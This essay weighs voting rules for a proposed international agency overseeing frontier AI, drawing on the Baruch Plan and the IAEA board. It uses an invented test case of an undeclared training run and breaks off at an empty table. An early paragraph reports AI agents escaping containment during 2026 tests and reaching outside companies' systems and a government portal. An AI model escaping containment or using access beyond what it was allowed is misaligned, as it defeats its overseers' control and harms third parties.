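# Vetoes, Majorities and Membership in an International Agency for Frontier AI

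## What an AI agency would decide, and what counts as a veto

An international agency for frontier AI would let states jointly oversee the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their development. No such agency exists, but politicians, scientists and company heads have proposed several, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The proposals usually leave open how members would vote. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the unsettled questions.

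The choice matters because the state that an agency would most need to restrain is also the one best able to block it or stay out. This strongest member is the state with the most frontier AI capacity, at present the United States. It has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, and other members would probably look to it for much of the money and expertise. A limit on training that binds Norway and Kenya but not the United States would restrain very little. There is a real chance that the United States would stay out. Arab News reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

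The question became pressing in 2026 because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools and network access, broke into outside systems during tests. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the main cases. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its systems had reached third parties after a configuration error gave them internet access. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health-statistics portal. On 21 September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, and two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. In October,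 around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee containment standards, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

By December nobody had founded the agency, and several initiatives overlapped. Regroup Playbook counted more than 30 countries backing the Finnish and Norwegian call. The launch signatories in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. On 9 November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that the French group CeSIA considers too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework with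 independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on the subject for 15 December. China's own initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, held its first summit in Beijing.

### The decisions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the regulatory work of an international body into four functions: setting safety norms and standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance through audits and licences, and controlling inputs such as computing power. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment.

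The calls of autumn 2026 are more modest. Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. In their letter, the scientists ask for containment standards and a registry of serious incidents. Neither list includes stopping a training run or punishing anyone, which probably makes both easier to sign. A state has less reason to insist on a veto over a body that can only publish and convene than over one that can give orders.

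An agency with the full range of powers would take at least these decisions:

- setting limits and standards, such as the largest training run a company may carry out or the tests a model must pass before release;
- ordering an inspection of a data centre or a company, including a site that the host state never declared;
- finding a violation, which means adopting as the agency's own view that a member broke a rule;
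- halting a training run, or keeping a finished model out of use;
- imposing penalties, from the loss of voting rights to the loss of trade (Macron has already argued that agreement to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) relates);
- admitting new members, and perhaps suspending old ones;
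- amending the agency's rules, the voting rules included.

A founding treaty can set different voting rules for these decisions. For example, it could require a bare majority to order an inspection, two thirds to halt a training run and unanimity to amend the treaty. Whether a state has a veto therefore depends on the decision. A veto over amendments is easy to overlook, but it lets a state keep every other privilege it won at the founding, however far its share of the world's AI capacity later falls.

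Every other item on the list also depends on the first, because nobody can find a breach of a limit that was never written down. In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary announced this in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains it. Both sides may be sincere, but an inspector would have no written terms to check their conduct against.

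### Finding, decision, enforcement

Acting against a violator takes three stages: a finding that establishes the facts, a decision about how to respond, and enforcement of that decision. A state can escape by blocking any one of them.

At the finding stage, the state under investigation can keep inspectors out, withhold records or dispute what the records mean. Some observers doubt that inspectors could verify much even if the state cooperated. Regroup Playbook argues that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for AI because it is software that is easy to copy, modify and share across borders. This argument is strong for a finished model, which fits on a few storage drives, but weaker for a very large training run, which occupies thousands of specialised chips and draws a great deal of electricity for weeks or months. Ho and colleagues thought that control over inputs could make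 monitoring more feasible, but they also expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult. The second judgment is the relevant one for a case against the United States.

Members vote at the decision stage, so formal vetoes apply there. But a chair can also block a decision by keeping an item off the agenda, and members can do so by sending the report back for more study. The block may also come from another body. The IAEA's board decides most matters by majority, but a case that calls for binding sanctions goes on to the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto.

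Enforcement is the hardest task for an agency with no police or territory. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, and they stayed off for 18 days, as Biometric Update recounts. The US government could give this order because it had jurisdiction over Anthropic. An international agency that wanted the same result would have to persuade that government to act.

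Regroup Playbook favors the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards and leaves national regulators to implement and enforce them. This has worked well in aviation because a national regulator normally wants its own airlines to fly safely. It offers little when the state itself is accused, because the regulator that would have to enforce the decision works for that state.

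### Voting rules

| Rule | What a proposal needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member agrees | The European Union admits a new state only if all its current members agree |
| Consensus | No member objects; usually there is no vote | The World Trade Organization normally acts when no member present formally objects |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | The UN General Assembly on ordinary questions |
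| Supermajority | A stated share above one half | The General Assembly on important questions, which need two thirds |
| Weighted voting | Members hold different numbers of votes, under any of the thresholds above | The International Monetary Fund (IMF), where votes largely follow financial contributions |

A single member can stop a proposal under either unanimity or consensus. But under consensus, a reluctant state can let a measure pass by keeping quiet, which is easier to explain at home than a vote in favour.

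How a treaty treats abstentions can matter as much as the size of the majority it requires. Suppose an agency has 40 members, and 15 vote for a proposal, 10 vote against and 15 abstain. If the treaty requires a majority of votes cast, the proposal passes with 15 of 25. If it requires a majority of all members, the proposal needs 21 votes and fails. States that fear the strongest member but do not want to defend it will tend to abstain, so the rule on abstentions could decide the cases the agency was created to handle.

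### Formal and de facto vetoes

A formal veto is a rule that lets one member stop a decision alone. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto on all but procedural matters. Under unanimity or consensus rules, every member has one.

A de facto veto is the same power without a rule that grants it. It can arise from arithmetic. Let a decision need a share *q* of all the votes, and let one member hold a share *w*. If that member refuses, the others can gather at most 1 − *w*, so it can block alone whenever

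*w* > 1 − *q*.

In the IMF, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5 per cent. Because this is more than 15 per cent, it can block those decisions alone, although the IMF's rules do not say by name that it has a veto. If the threshold were two thirds, it would need more than a third of the votes to do the same. In a body of 100 members with equal votes, no state can block a decision alone unless the threshold is above 99 per cent.

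A de facto veto can also come from what a member controls. If the chips, the data centres and most of the people who understand them are in one country, the agency needs that country's help to inspect anything important, and helping slowly can often block an inspection as effectively as refusing. The ability to leave can also give a member a veto. If its departure would make the agency pointless, a hint that it might leave may be enough for the others to drop a proposal before anybody calls a vote. Vetoes of this kind are hard to study because they don't appear in the voting record.

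The strongest member of an AI agency could block a decision by walking out, but it would lose more that way than by casting a formal veto. A permanent member of the Security Council that vetoes a resolution takes some criticism and keeps its seat. A member that walks out of an AI agency publicly gives up its say in the rules and its view of what rivals are building, and the accusation against it remains open. Some states will accept these losses, while others will refuse or accept them only when the stakes are very high. A charter without formal vetoes may therefore change what the strongest member does, even if it cannot bind that member in the last resort.

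### Decisiveness and inclusiveness

Decisiveness is how readily a body reaches a decision and carries it out. Inclusiveness is how many states have a real say in its decisions. Barbados, for example, could join an agency and speak at every session without influencing any decision. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at the November summit that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. She also wanted a "kill switch" written into the sale of AI models, so that her government could cut off access in an emergency. That would give Barbados control over a model's use at home but not over a training run abroad.

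The two aims can conflict because each additional state with a real say brings another interest to satisfy and, under consensus, another possible refusal. If each member independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a typical proposal, 20 members would reach consensus about 67 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67), and 100 members about 13 per cent of the time. Real states do not decide independently, because they follow allies and trade favours. The figures therefore illustrate only that consensus gets harder as membership grows, not by how much.

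Small forums do seem to move faster. *International AI Institutions* observes that clubs such as the G7 and the OECD can often set policy more quickly than wider bodies, but it attributes this to their members already being somewhat aligned. The United States and China lack that alignment. They did agree at their first AI dialogue, in September 2026, to set up a channel for major AI incidents, and they scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Such a channel requires little of either side. When one of them is accused of something, a two-member body in which each has a veto could be slower than a hundred-member body that votes by simple majority. How much inclusion slows decisions therefore depends on the voting rule that comes with it.

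Including more states may also make an agency more decisive by helping it carry out its decisions. States that had no part in making a decision have less reason to help enforce it, and some of them host data centres or sell components that a violator would need. According to a figure from Guterres reported by allAfrica, 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never before joined a discussion of AI.

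### The test case

The designs for an agency are easiest to compare on a single case. The facts below are invented.

1. The United States, China and many other states belong to the agency. All have accepted a limit, L, on the total number of computing operations in any one training run. Each must declare in advance every run larger than a tenth of L, and each answers for the companies on its territory.
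2. Inspectors report that a US company carried out a run of about 3L over four months in one data centre. The United States had declared nothing.
3. The evidence consists of electricity use and chip records from a routine visit. The inspectors put the true figure between 2L and 4L, so even their lowest estimate is above the limit. They have not seen the training logs or the model.
4. The United States denies the violation. It maintains that the chips were answering customers' requests with existing models and doing small training jobs, none of them large enough to declare. It refuses a second visit on grounds of national security and trade secrets.
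5. The run is over. The company has the finished model, plans to release it in 90 days and has enough chips to begin another run at once.
6. The inspectors ask the agency to find a violation; to order access to the logs and the model, with no release before they have examined it and no further run above L; and to impose penalties if the United States does not comply within 30 days.
7. Most members believe the inspectors, and China favours action. Several close allies of the United States depend on it for chips and AI services and have not committed themselves.

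The evidence is good but incomplete, as it would probably be in practice, and the American explanation is not absurd. Serving customers and training a model both keep chips busy, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from electricity records alone. A government that would rather not confront Washington therefore has a defensible reason to ask for more time. If enough members ask, the company releases the model on day 90 without the United States having to cast a vote.

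## No member may block: the Baruch Plan and its heirs

Under the simplest design for an agency, no member can block a decision alone. The United States, for example, would speak and vote on an inspectors' report, but if it were outvoted, the decision would stand.

The argument for this design starts with the other members. Suppose China is deciding whether to keep to a limit on training runs. Compared with a world without any limit, it gains *b* if the strongest member keeps to the limit as well, and it loses *c* if it holds back while the strongest member does not. Let *p* be the chance, in China's estimate, that the strongest member complies. Keeping to the limit then pays only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

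*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If falling behind would be three times as bad as mutual restraint would be good, *p* has to be above 75 per cent. A veto lowers *p* because the strongest member can break the limit and then veto any action against it. The other members know this when they sign, so they have reason to prepare their own training runs before anyone has broken the limit. At the extreme, if the strongest state can suspend a ban for itself, no other state has a reason to comply.

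The United States made a version of this argument in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate the control of atomic energy, addressed the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had created that January. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. He then proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with punishments that no great power could veto.

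### An authority that owns the dangerous part

Other people designed most of the control system Baruch proposed. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked his deputy Dean Acheson to lead a committee on international control of atomic energy. Acheson's committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was a member of the board.

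*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March, rejected the two obvious solutions. It argued that relying on a simple agreement to outlaw atomic weapons was unrealistic, and that international inspection could not make such an agreement effective enough. Power stations and bombs use much of the same material and equipment, so an inspector would often have to guess what the owner intended.

They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium or control them through leases. It would run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could make material for a bomb, and do its own research, including on weapons. States could keep the safe activities, such as civilian power stations, under the authority's licence and inspection. Any unlicensed uranium mine would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for.

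A technical weakness of the scheme was that the authority would supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope meant to make it useless for explosives. Other scientists criticised this idea soon after publication. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about AI. They judge that the hope placed in denaturing was misguided and that the planners could plausibly have known it.

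The report offered warning but no system of penalties, and the authority would have had no army. The consultants wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles over many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. They described such a seizure as "a clear signal of warlike intent".

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress, describes how one member of the group imagined a violation would unfold. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to remove the authority's multinational staff from a plant. Even with good scientists, he needs about a year to produce a bomb. Meanwhile, the other countries get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant before his bomb is ready. Nobody votes in this scenario. The authority's job is to make the violation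 impossible to miss, and each state then decides for itself what to do.

### Baruch adds punishment

Baruch thought this far too weak. He estimated that the plan gave between three months and a year of warning, and technical progress could shorten even that. He wanted the treaty to name penalties in advance, but the heaviest penalty was war, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to the Australian government, quotes the passage in which Baruch called punishment the very heart of the security system and stressed that he wanted to remove the veto only for this problem.

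Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed the idea of sanctions. According to Wu, they apparently considered it unworkable in the political circumstances of the time. Lilienthal granted that their plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable. The military leaders Baruch consulted disagreed. Eisenhower and Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while Spaatz of the Air Force liked them. Baruch kept pressing Byrnes, and Truman eventually approved both the sanctions and the removal of the veto, although the US government had insisted on the Security Council veto only a year before.

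A later American memorandum explained how the rule would work. It listed the serious violations:

- illegal possession or use of a bomb, or illegal possession of material suitable for one;
- seizure of a plant that belonged to the authority or held its licence;
- wilful interference with the authority's work;
- dangerous projects without a licence.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Security Council would choose the response to serious violations, and no permanent member could block it. The atomic authority would settle lesser matters itself, and the Council could enforce its decisions as procedural questions, to which the veto did not apply anyway. The American negotiators argued that this did not damage the UN Charter, because states would freely accept the exception to the veto by signing the treaty.

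The memorandum also suggested broadening the definition of "armed attack", which triggers the right of self-defence under the Charter, so that it could include preparations for an atomic attack. This would have let states respond to a violation without asking the Council, which is close to what the consultants had imagined for Ruritania.

Several critics immediately objected that such a right made the fight over the veto pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down too, and a veto there would hardly matter. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that the remaining signatories would be free to take any action they thought necessary, including declaring war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and call the veto "strategically irrelevant". This seems right for a war between great powers. It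 is less convincing for measures short of war, such as cutting off a violator's fuel supplies, which states are more willing to take when a common decision covers them all.

### Controls first or disarmament first

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal on 19 June. Smith (1946) reported in a telegram to Washington that its core was a ban on producing and using atomic weapons, and the destruction of existing stocks. Gromyko wanted the stocks destroyed within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle compliance and the exchange of information, and the veto would remain. In July Gromyko said that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members.

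The two governments also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, while the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs and never said exactly when that would be. In his letter presenting the report, Acheson noted that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the agency began work. The majority in the commission would say only that the weapons should be eliminated once safeguards gave security to all participants. By 1947 the negotiators could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The American side cared most about the nuclear fuel inside a dismantled bomb, while the Soviet side refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destroying the weapons.

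Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, with no comparable American disclosure at that stage. Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union had two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto". Because the United States would give up little in the early stages, it could abandon the process halfway and keep what it had learned. The plan removed everybody's formal veto but left the strongest state with a de facto one. The same could happen in an AI agency that opened every other country's data centres to inspection in its first stage and American ones only later.

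### A majority that was always going to win

The commission voted at the end of December 1946. Ten members supported the plan, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the ten votes are those of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then reported to the Council.)

Both positions are easier to understand given these numbers. If an authority had decided by majority among roughly these states, the Soviet Union would have lost whenever it disagreed with the United States. Wu notes that the Soviet government certainly knew how little voting support it had in the United Nations, although she treats the effect of this on its atomic policy as a matter for speculation. The Soviet Union would also have had to accept foreign officials with real authority on its territory, who might learn which sites an enemy would want to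 bomb.

American officials expected violations to come mainly from the Soviet Union or one of its allies. They did not think the United States would need a veto, so they saw little loss in giving it up.

This limits what we can infer from the Baruch Plan about an AI agency. The plan shows that the strongest state may offer to abolish the veto when it trusts the majority. An American government could not count on such a majority today. The United States was not among the first backers of the Finnish and Norwegian call, and an agency open to all states would include many that want the leading companies restrained. On the voting rule, the United States in 2026 is probably closer to the Soviet position in 1946 than to its own position then.

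### Did the veto sink the plan?

Accounts of the Baruch Plan often blame the veto, but they use the word for both a blocking vote in the Security Council and a state's refusal to join a treaty. Guerreschi, in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, writes that the Security Council veto stood in the way of a plan that would have created something like a democratic world government. Yet the plan won the December vote, and no member cast a veto. It still needed the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories, and a majority could not consent to that on its behalf. The Soviet Union would have been just as free to refuse the treaty even without a Security Council veto.

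Others blame Baruch's attempt to abolish the veto. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, attributes the Soviet abstention to unwillingness to give up the veto, though it adds that the stated reason was the plan's failure to prohibit the bomb. There is decent evidence that the clause did harm. *Faces to the Sun*, a Time report from the period, describes delegates who applauded Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The historian Bechhoefer, whom Wu cites, thought Moscow read the clause as an attack on the whole postwar settlement. Baruch also left himself little room to trade the clause away, because he had so often told the American public that it was essential.

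In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment under which the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans did not explore what those cases might be. Wu considers this a possible missed opportunity, because doing so would have moved the argument from the Security Council veto to the inspectors' powers, a much less sensitive subject.

The plan would almost certainly have failed even without the clause. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection on the Soviet response,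 shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

American support was also weak. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it had, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. Many officials thought the American monopoly would last for years and wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

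Zaidi and Dafoe also point to a problem that no voting rule could solve. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed so much about the Soviet Union that Moscow would have seen it as a threat to its survival. Removing the veto clause from the plan would not have solved this problem, ended Stalin's bomb programme or settled the quarrel over who would disarm first. The Soviet Union was going to refuse the plan anyway, and the clause gave it a respectable reason to do so.

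The evidence for the Soviet side is thinner than for the American, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They therefore draw their lessons mostly from how people behaved. A radical scheme can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed, as happened after Hiroshima. Such a scheme may need the support of hard-headed people who care mainly about national power, but they can withdraw it quickly. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable, and Baruch's team then lost interest in any agreement that required substantial American compromises.

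They also list ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the work, the technology is already spread through the economy, and verification looks harder. A state that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. These differences mostly make control harder. But they also thought in 2021 that the great powers were less locked into zero-sum conflict than in 1946 and knew more about one another.

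### A founding text that no state can block

Several well-known people in AI have pointed to the Baruch Plan as a model. Guerreschi lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among them, and says that they do not belong to his organisation, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. People can be interested in the plan without supporting its rule on the veto. The coalition, which began in 2024, has the most developed proposal on the veto, because Guerreschi wants to remove it one stage earlier, from the writing of the treaty.

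His model is the United States Constitution. In 1786 delegates from five American states met at Annapolis at Virginia's invitation, which led to the Constitutional Convention of 1787. The existing rules required every state to agree to an amendment, so any one of the thirteen could block reform. The Convention avoided this by declaring that nine ratifications would be enough.

In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance we need for AI?*, Guerreschi proposes repeating the procedure with countries. As few as seven diverse states would design the process and recruit dozens more. They would then convene a constituent assembly to write a founding charter, which would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it. The United States and China could join at any time, on equal terms or with somewhat more say than the rest. In *Harnessing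 AI*, Guerreschi adds that votes in the assembly would depend mainly on population and GDP.

Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, argues against leaving the draft to Washington and Beijing alone. He says that outsiders could not judge the progress of such talks until the two governments published a finished treaty, and that other states would then refuse to obey very strict bans they had not fully taken part in writing. This objection is serious because a limit on training has to hold in every country with enough chips.

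The main objection is that the strongest states need not attend. Even if no state can veto the charter, under ordinary treaty law it binds only those that accept it. Even in the American precedent, the Constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island boycotted the Convention and held out until 1790, but it was small and surrounded by the new union. An AI assembly without the United States would be more like a Convention without Virginia, the most populous state, which was there from the start and supplied the first draft.

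In *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)*, Guerreschi replies that the process should aim for the great powers' approval but not require it at the start. He argues that if each of them must agree before anybody begins, nothing will ever begin. He therefore calls on a critical mass of other states to lead the way, since nearly all of them are powerless over AI on their own.

This is a good answer to who should write the first draft. Seven governments can easily produce a text, and a concrete text with forty ratifications is harder to dismiss than an appeal. But it does not explain why the United States would then sign. The United States would need either an inducement from the members, such as access to their markets, or its own fear of a danger it could not handle alone.

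The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has since moved much closer to the objection. In a later appeal for funds, Guerreschi writes that a perfect treaty with 100 signatories would not matter without the United States and China, and that everything is in the hands of two men, Trump and Xi. The coalition calls Trump "the bottleneck" and is trying to influence the dozen people it thinks could persuade him. Its members may still want an assembly to finish the charter, but for the first step they now depend on the consent of the two governments that the assembly was supposed to keep from blocking the text.

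### The test case without a veto

Suppose first that the United States has joined and that the agency decides by a simple majority of votes cast. Most members believe the inspectors, so the agency can adopt the finding in its first week, order access to the logs and the model, and forbid both the release and any further run above L. Abstentions by American allies don't change the result. If the United States still refuses after 30 days, the same majority can impose penalties. A veto would have let the United States end the case, but without one it would have to defy an official decision in public, with about two months left before the planned release.

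Under the same rule, even if the American explanation is true, a majority that distrusts the United States could find a violation on electricity records and then demand the internal documents of the country's most valuable company. China would be among the states reading them. Moscow had much the same fear about foreign inspectors in 1946. A cautious agency could order access first and postpone the finding until its inspectors had seen the logs, but a bare majority rule does not require it to.

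Under the Acheson-Lilienthal method, the agency would own or operate every data centre large enough for a run above L. Its staff would be in the building, so the company would have to deceive or remove them before it could begin. At a steady pace, a run of 3L over four months would pass L after about 40 days, or after 30 to 60 days across the inspectors' range of 2L to 4L. Other states would have that long to react before the breach, compared with the year that the consultants expected after a seizure of atomic plants. This short interval supports Baruch's worry about slow debate, although a quick vote would help only if the members had already agreed on what to do next.

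If the United States had never attended the constituent assembly, the case would not arise. The company would train the same model in the same building, but its government would not have accepted L or promised to declare anything, and no inspector would have made the routine visit that produced the evidence.

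## A majority board on the pattern of the IAEA

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments founded a weaker agency in 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which decides by majority. President Eisenhower had proposed it to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The United States drafted its statute with seven other states, then revised it in a group of twelve that included the Soviet Union. The planners of 1946 had wanted an agency that owned the world's mines and reactors. The IAEA does not own them, and it cannot punish a state by force. But no member of its governing board, including the United States, can block a decision alone.

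The founders took a similar approach to the treaty's entry into force. The IAEA Statute took effect once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This meant that no single power could keep the agency from starting and that small states could not start it alone. An AI charter could borrow this clause, for example by requiring ratification by three of the five states with the most AI chips. That would rule out an agency with none of the leading states, which Guerreschi's constituent assembly could produce, but it would not make any particular leader join.

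### Who sits on the Board

All of the IAEA's roughly 180 members meet once a year in the General Conference. The Board of Governors, which has 35 members and meets several times a year, makes most of the decisions. States gain seats on the Board in two ways.

The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced state from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. This gives 13 designated members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which examines security agreements for lessons about AI. They serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again without limit.

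The General Conference elects the other 22 for two years, and none of them can be re-elected for the next term. Twenty of these seats belong to particular regions:

- Latin America has five;
- Western Europe and Africa have four each;
- Eastern Europe has three;
- the Middle East and South Asia have two between them;
- South East Asia and the Pacific have one, and so does the Far East.

Two further seats move around among groups of regions. North America has no elected seats, because the United States and Canada are both designated.

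The leading nuclear states therefore have permanent seats in practice, but no more votes than anyone else. Iran has complained since 2015 about this "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the Board's composition. The complaint has some merit, since the states that choose the designated members are mostly the ones that benefit. But the arrangement would help an AI agency by guaranteeing the United States and China a place in every discussion without giving either a veto.

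An AI agency would have to decide what "most advanced" means, because a ranking by chips would differ from one by models, researchers or investment. The IAEA never solved the same problem for nuclear technology. In 1988 a working group looked at six ways to share out the seats, including population, nuclear research capability and contributions to the budget, and reported "the futility of adopting any single factor". An expert group in the 1990s found reasonable support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. The Board manages without a formula because the ranking of nuclear states changes slowly. In AI, a state that builds several very large data centres might enter the top ten within two or three years, and the state it displaced would probably object.

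The first distribution of seats also tends to last. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but it takes effect only once two thirds of all members accept it. By 2025 only 68 had accepted, out of the 120 required. The required number rises as new members join, and was 96 in 2007.

A second condition of this amendment is that 90 per cent of those voting must approve a list that puts every member in a region. The list is sensitive, mainly because of the question of where Israel belongs, and some diplomats told Mayhew that its mere existence would be politically untouchable. Twelve states still belong to no region and cannot be elected. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, waited more than thirty years and got into the Far East group only after threatening to run against the Philippines for a seat in 2025.

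Yet an AI agency should probably copy one feature of the IAEA's rule on amendments. Once two thirds of the members have accepted an amendment, it applies to all of them. A state that dislikes the amendment can leave the IAEA but cannot block it, so the United States has no veto over the rules.

### How the Board votes

Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count. Setting the size of the budget and choosing the Director General, who runs the agency, both need two thirds. In the General Conference, two thirds must approve amendments, financial decisions and the suspension of a member. The Board can also decide by simple majority that other types of question need two thirds.

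No single state can block a decision, but 12 could stop a vote by staying away, because the Board cannot meet unless two thirds of its members, or 24, attend. The United States could try to persuade 11 others to join it, and governments may find it easier to miss a meeting than to vote that an American company did nothing wrong.

Board members often try to reach consensus before they vote, so an outvoted state can object that a resolution lacked it. When the Board voted against Iran in September 2026, Iran's mission complained that a political resolution had been "nonconsensually adopted", according to The Express Tribune (2026). The complaint has no legal effect, but it may affect how seriously states take the result.

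### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII of the Statute sets out what happens when inspectors think a state has broken its safeguards obligations. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that they report to the Director General through the deputy in charge of safeguards. The Director General must send the report to the Board, which decides whether the state is in non-compliance, a term the Statute does not define. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct the problem and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

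If the state does not correct the problem in a reasonable time, the Board can, on its own, cut off nuclear assistance, including assistance from another member, and ask for the return of materials and equipment. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, but only if the state has "persistently violated" its obligations.

These penalties work best against a state that depends on foreign help. In June 1994 the Board stopped most technical assistance to North Korea, which announced within days that it was leaving the agency. The United States gives far more nuclear assistance than it receives, so the same measures would hardly affect it.

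The permanent members of the Security Council cannot veto the Board's finding, its demand for correction or its report to the Council. Their veto applies only after the referral, when the Council decides whether to impose sanctions or authorise force. That decision takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member, so a permanent member outvoted at the Board can still block enforcement. As Wasil and colleagues note, the IAEA itself mainly supplies information for the Council's decision.

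Although the Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance, the Board has also controlled when it does so by voting separately on the finding and the referral. According to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not refer it until February 2006. It made a second finding in June 2025 and referred Iran in September 2026, almost fifteen months later. Such a delay gives diplomats time to find a settlement, but it also gives the accused state a second chance to gather votes. For AI, fifteen months can be longer than the useful life of the model in dispute.

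### What happened to the states the Board referred

By 2022 there had been six cases of non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. They concerned Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya were easy cases because their governments had disclosed the violations themselves.

Iraq was unusual for a different reason, in that the Security Council was already determined to act. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991, and in August the Council condemned the violations that the Board had established. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a referral can move a reluctant Council.

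The other three states disputed the charges or refused to cooperate:

| State and date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained | What followed in the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
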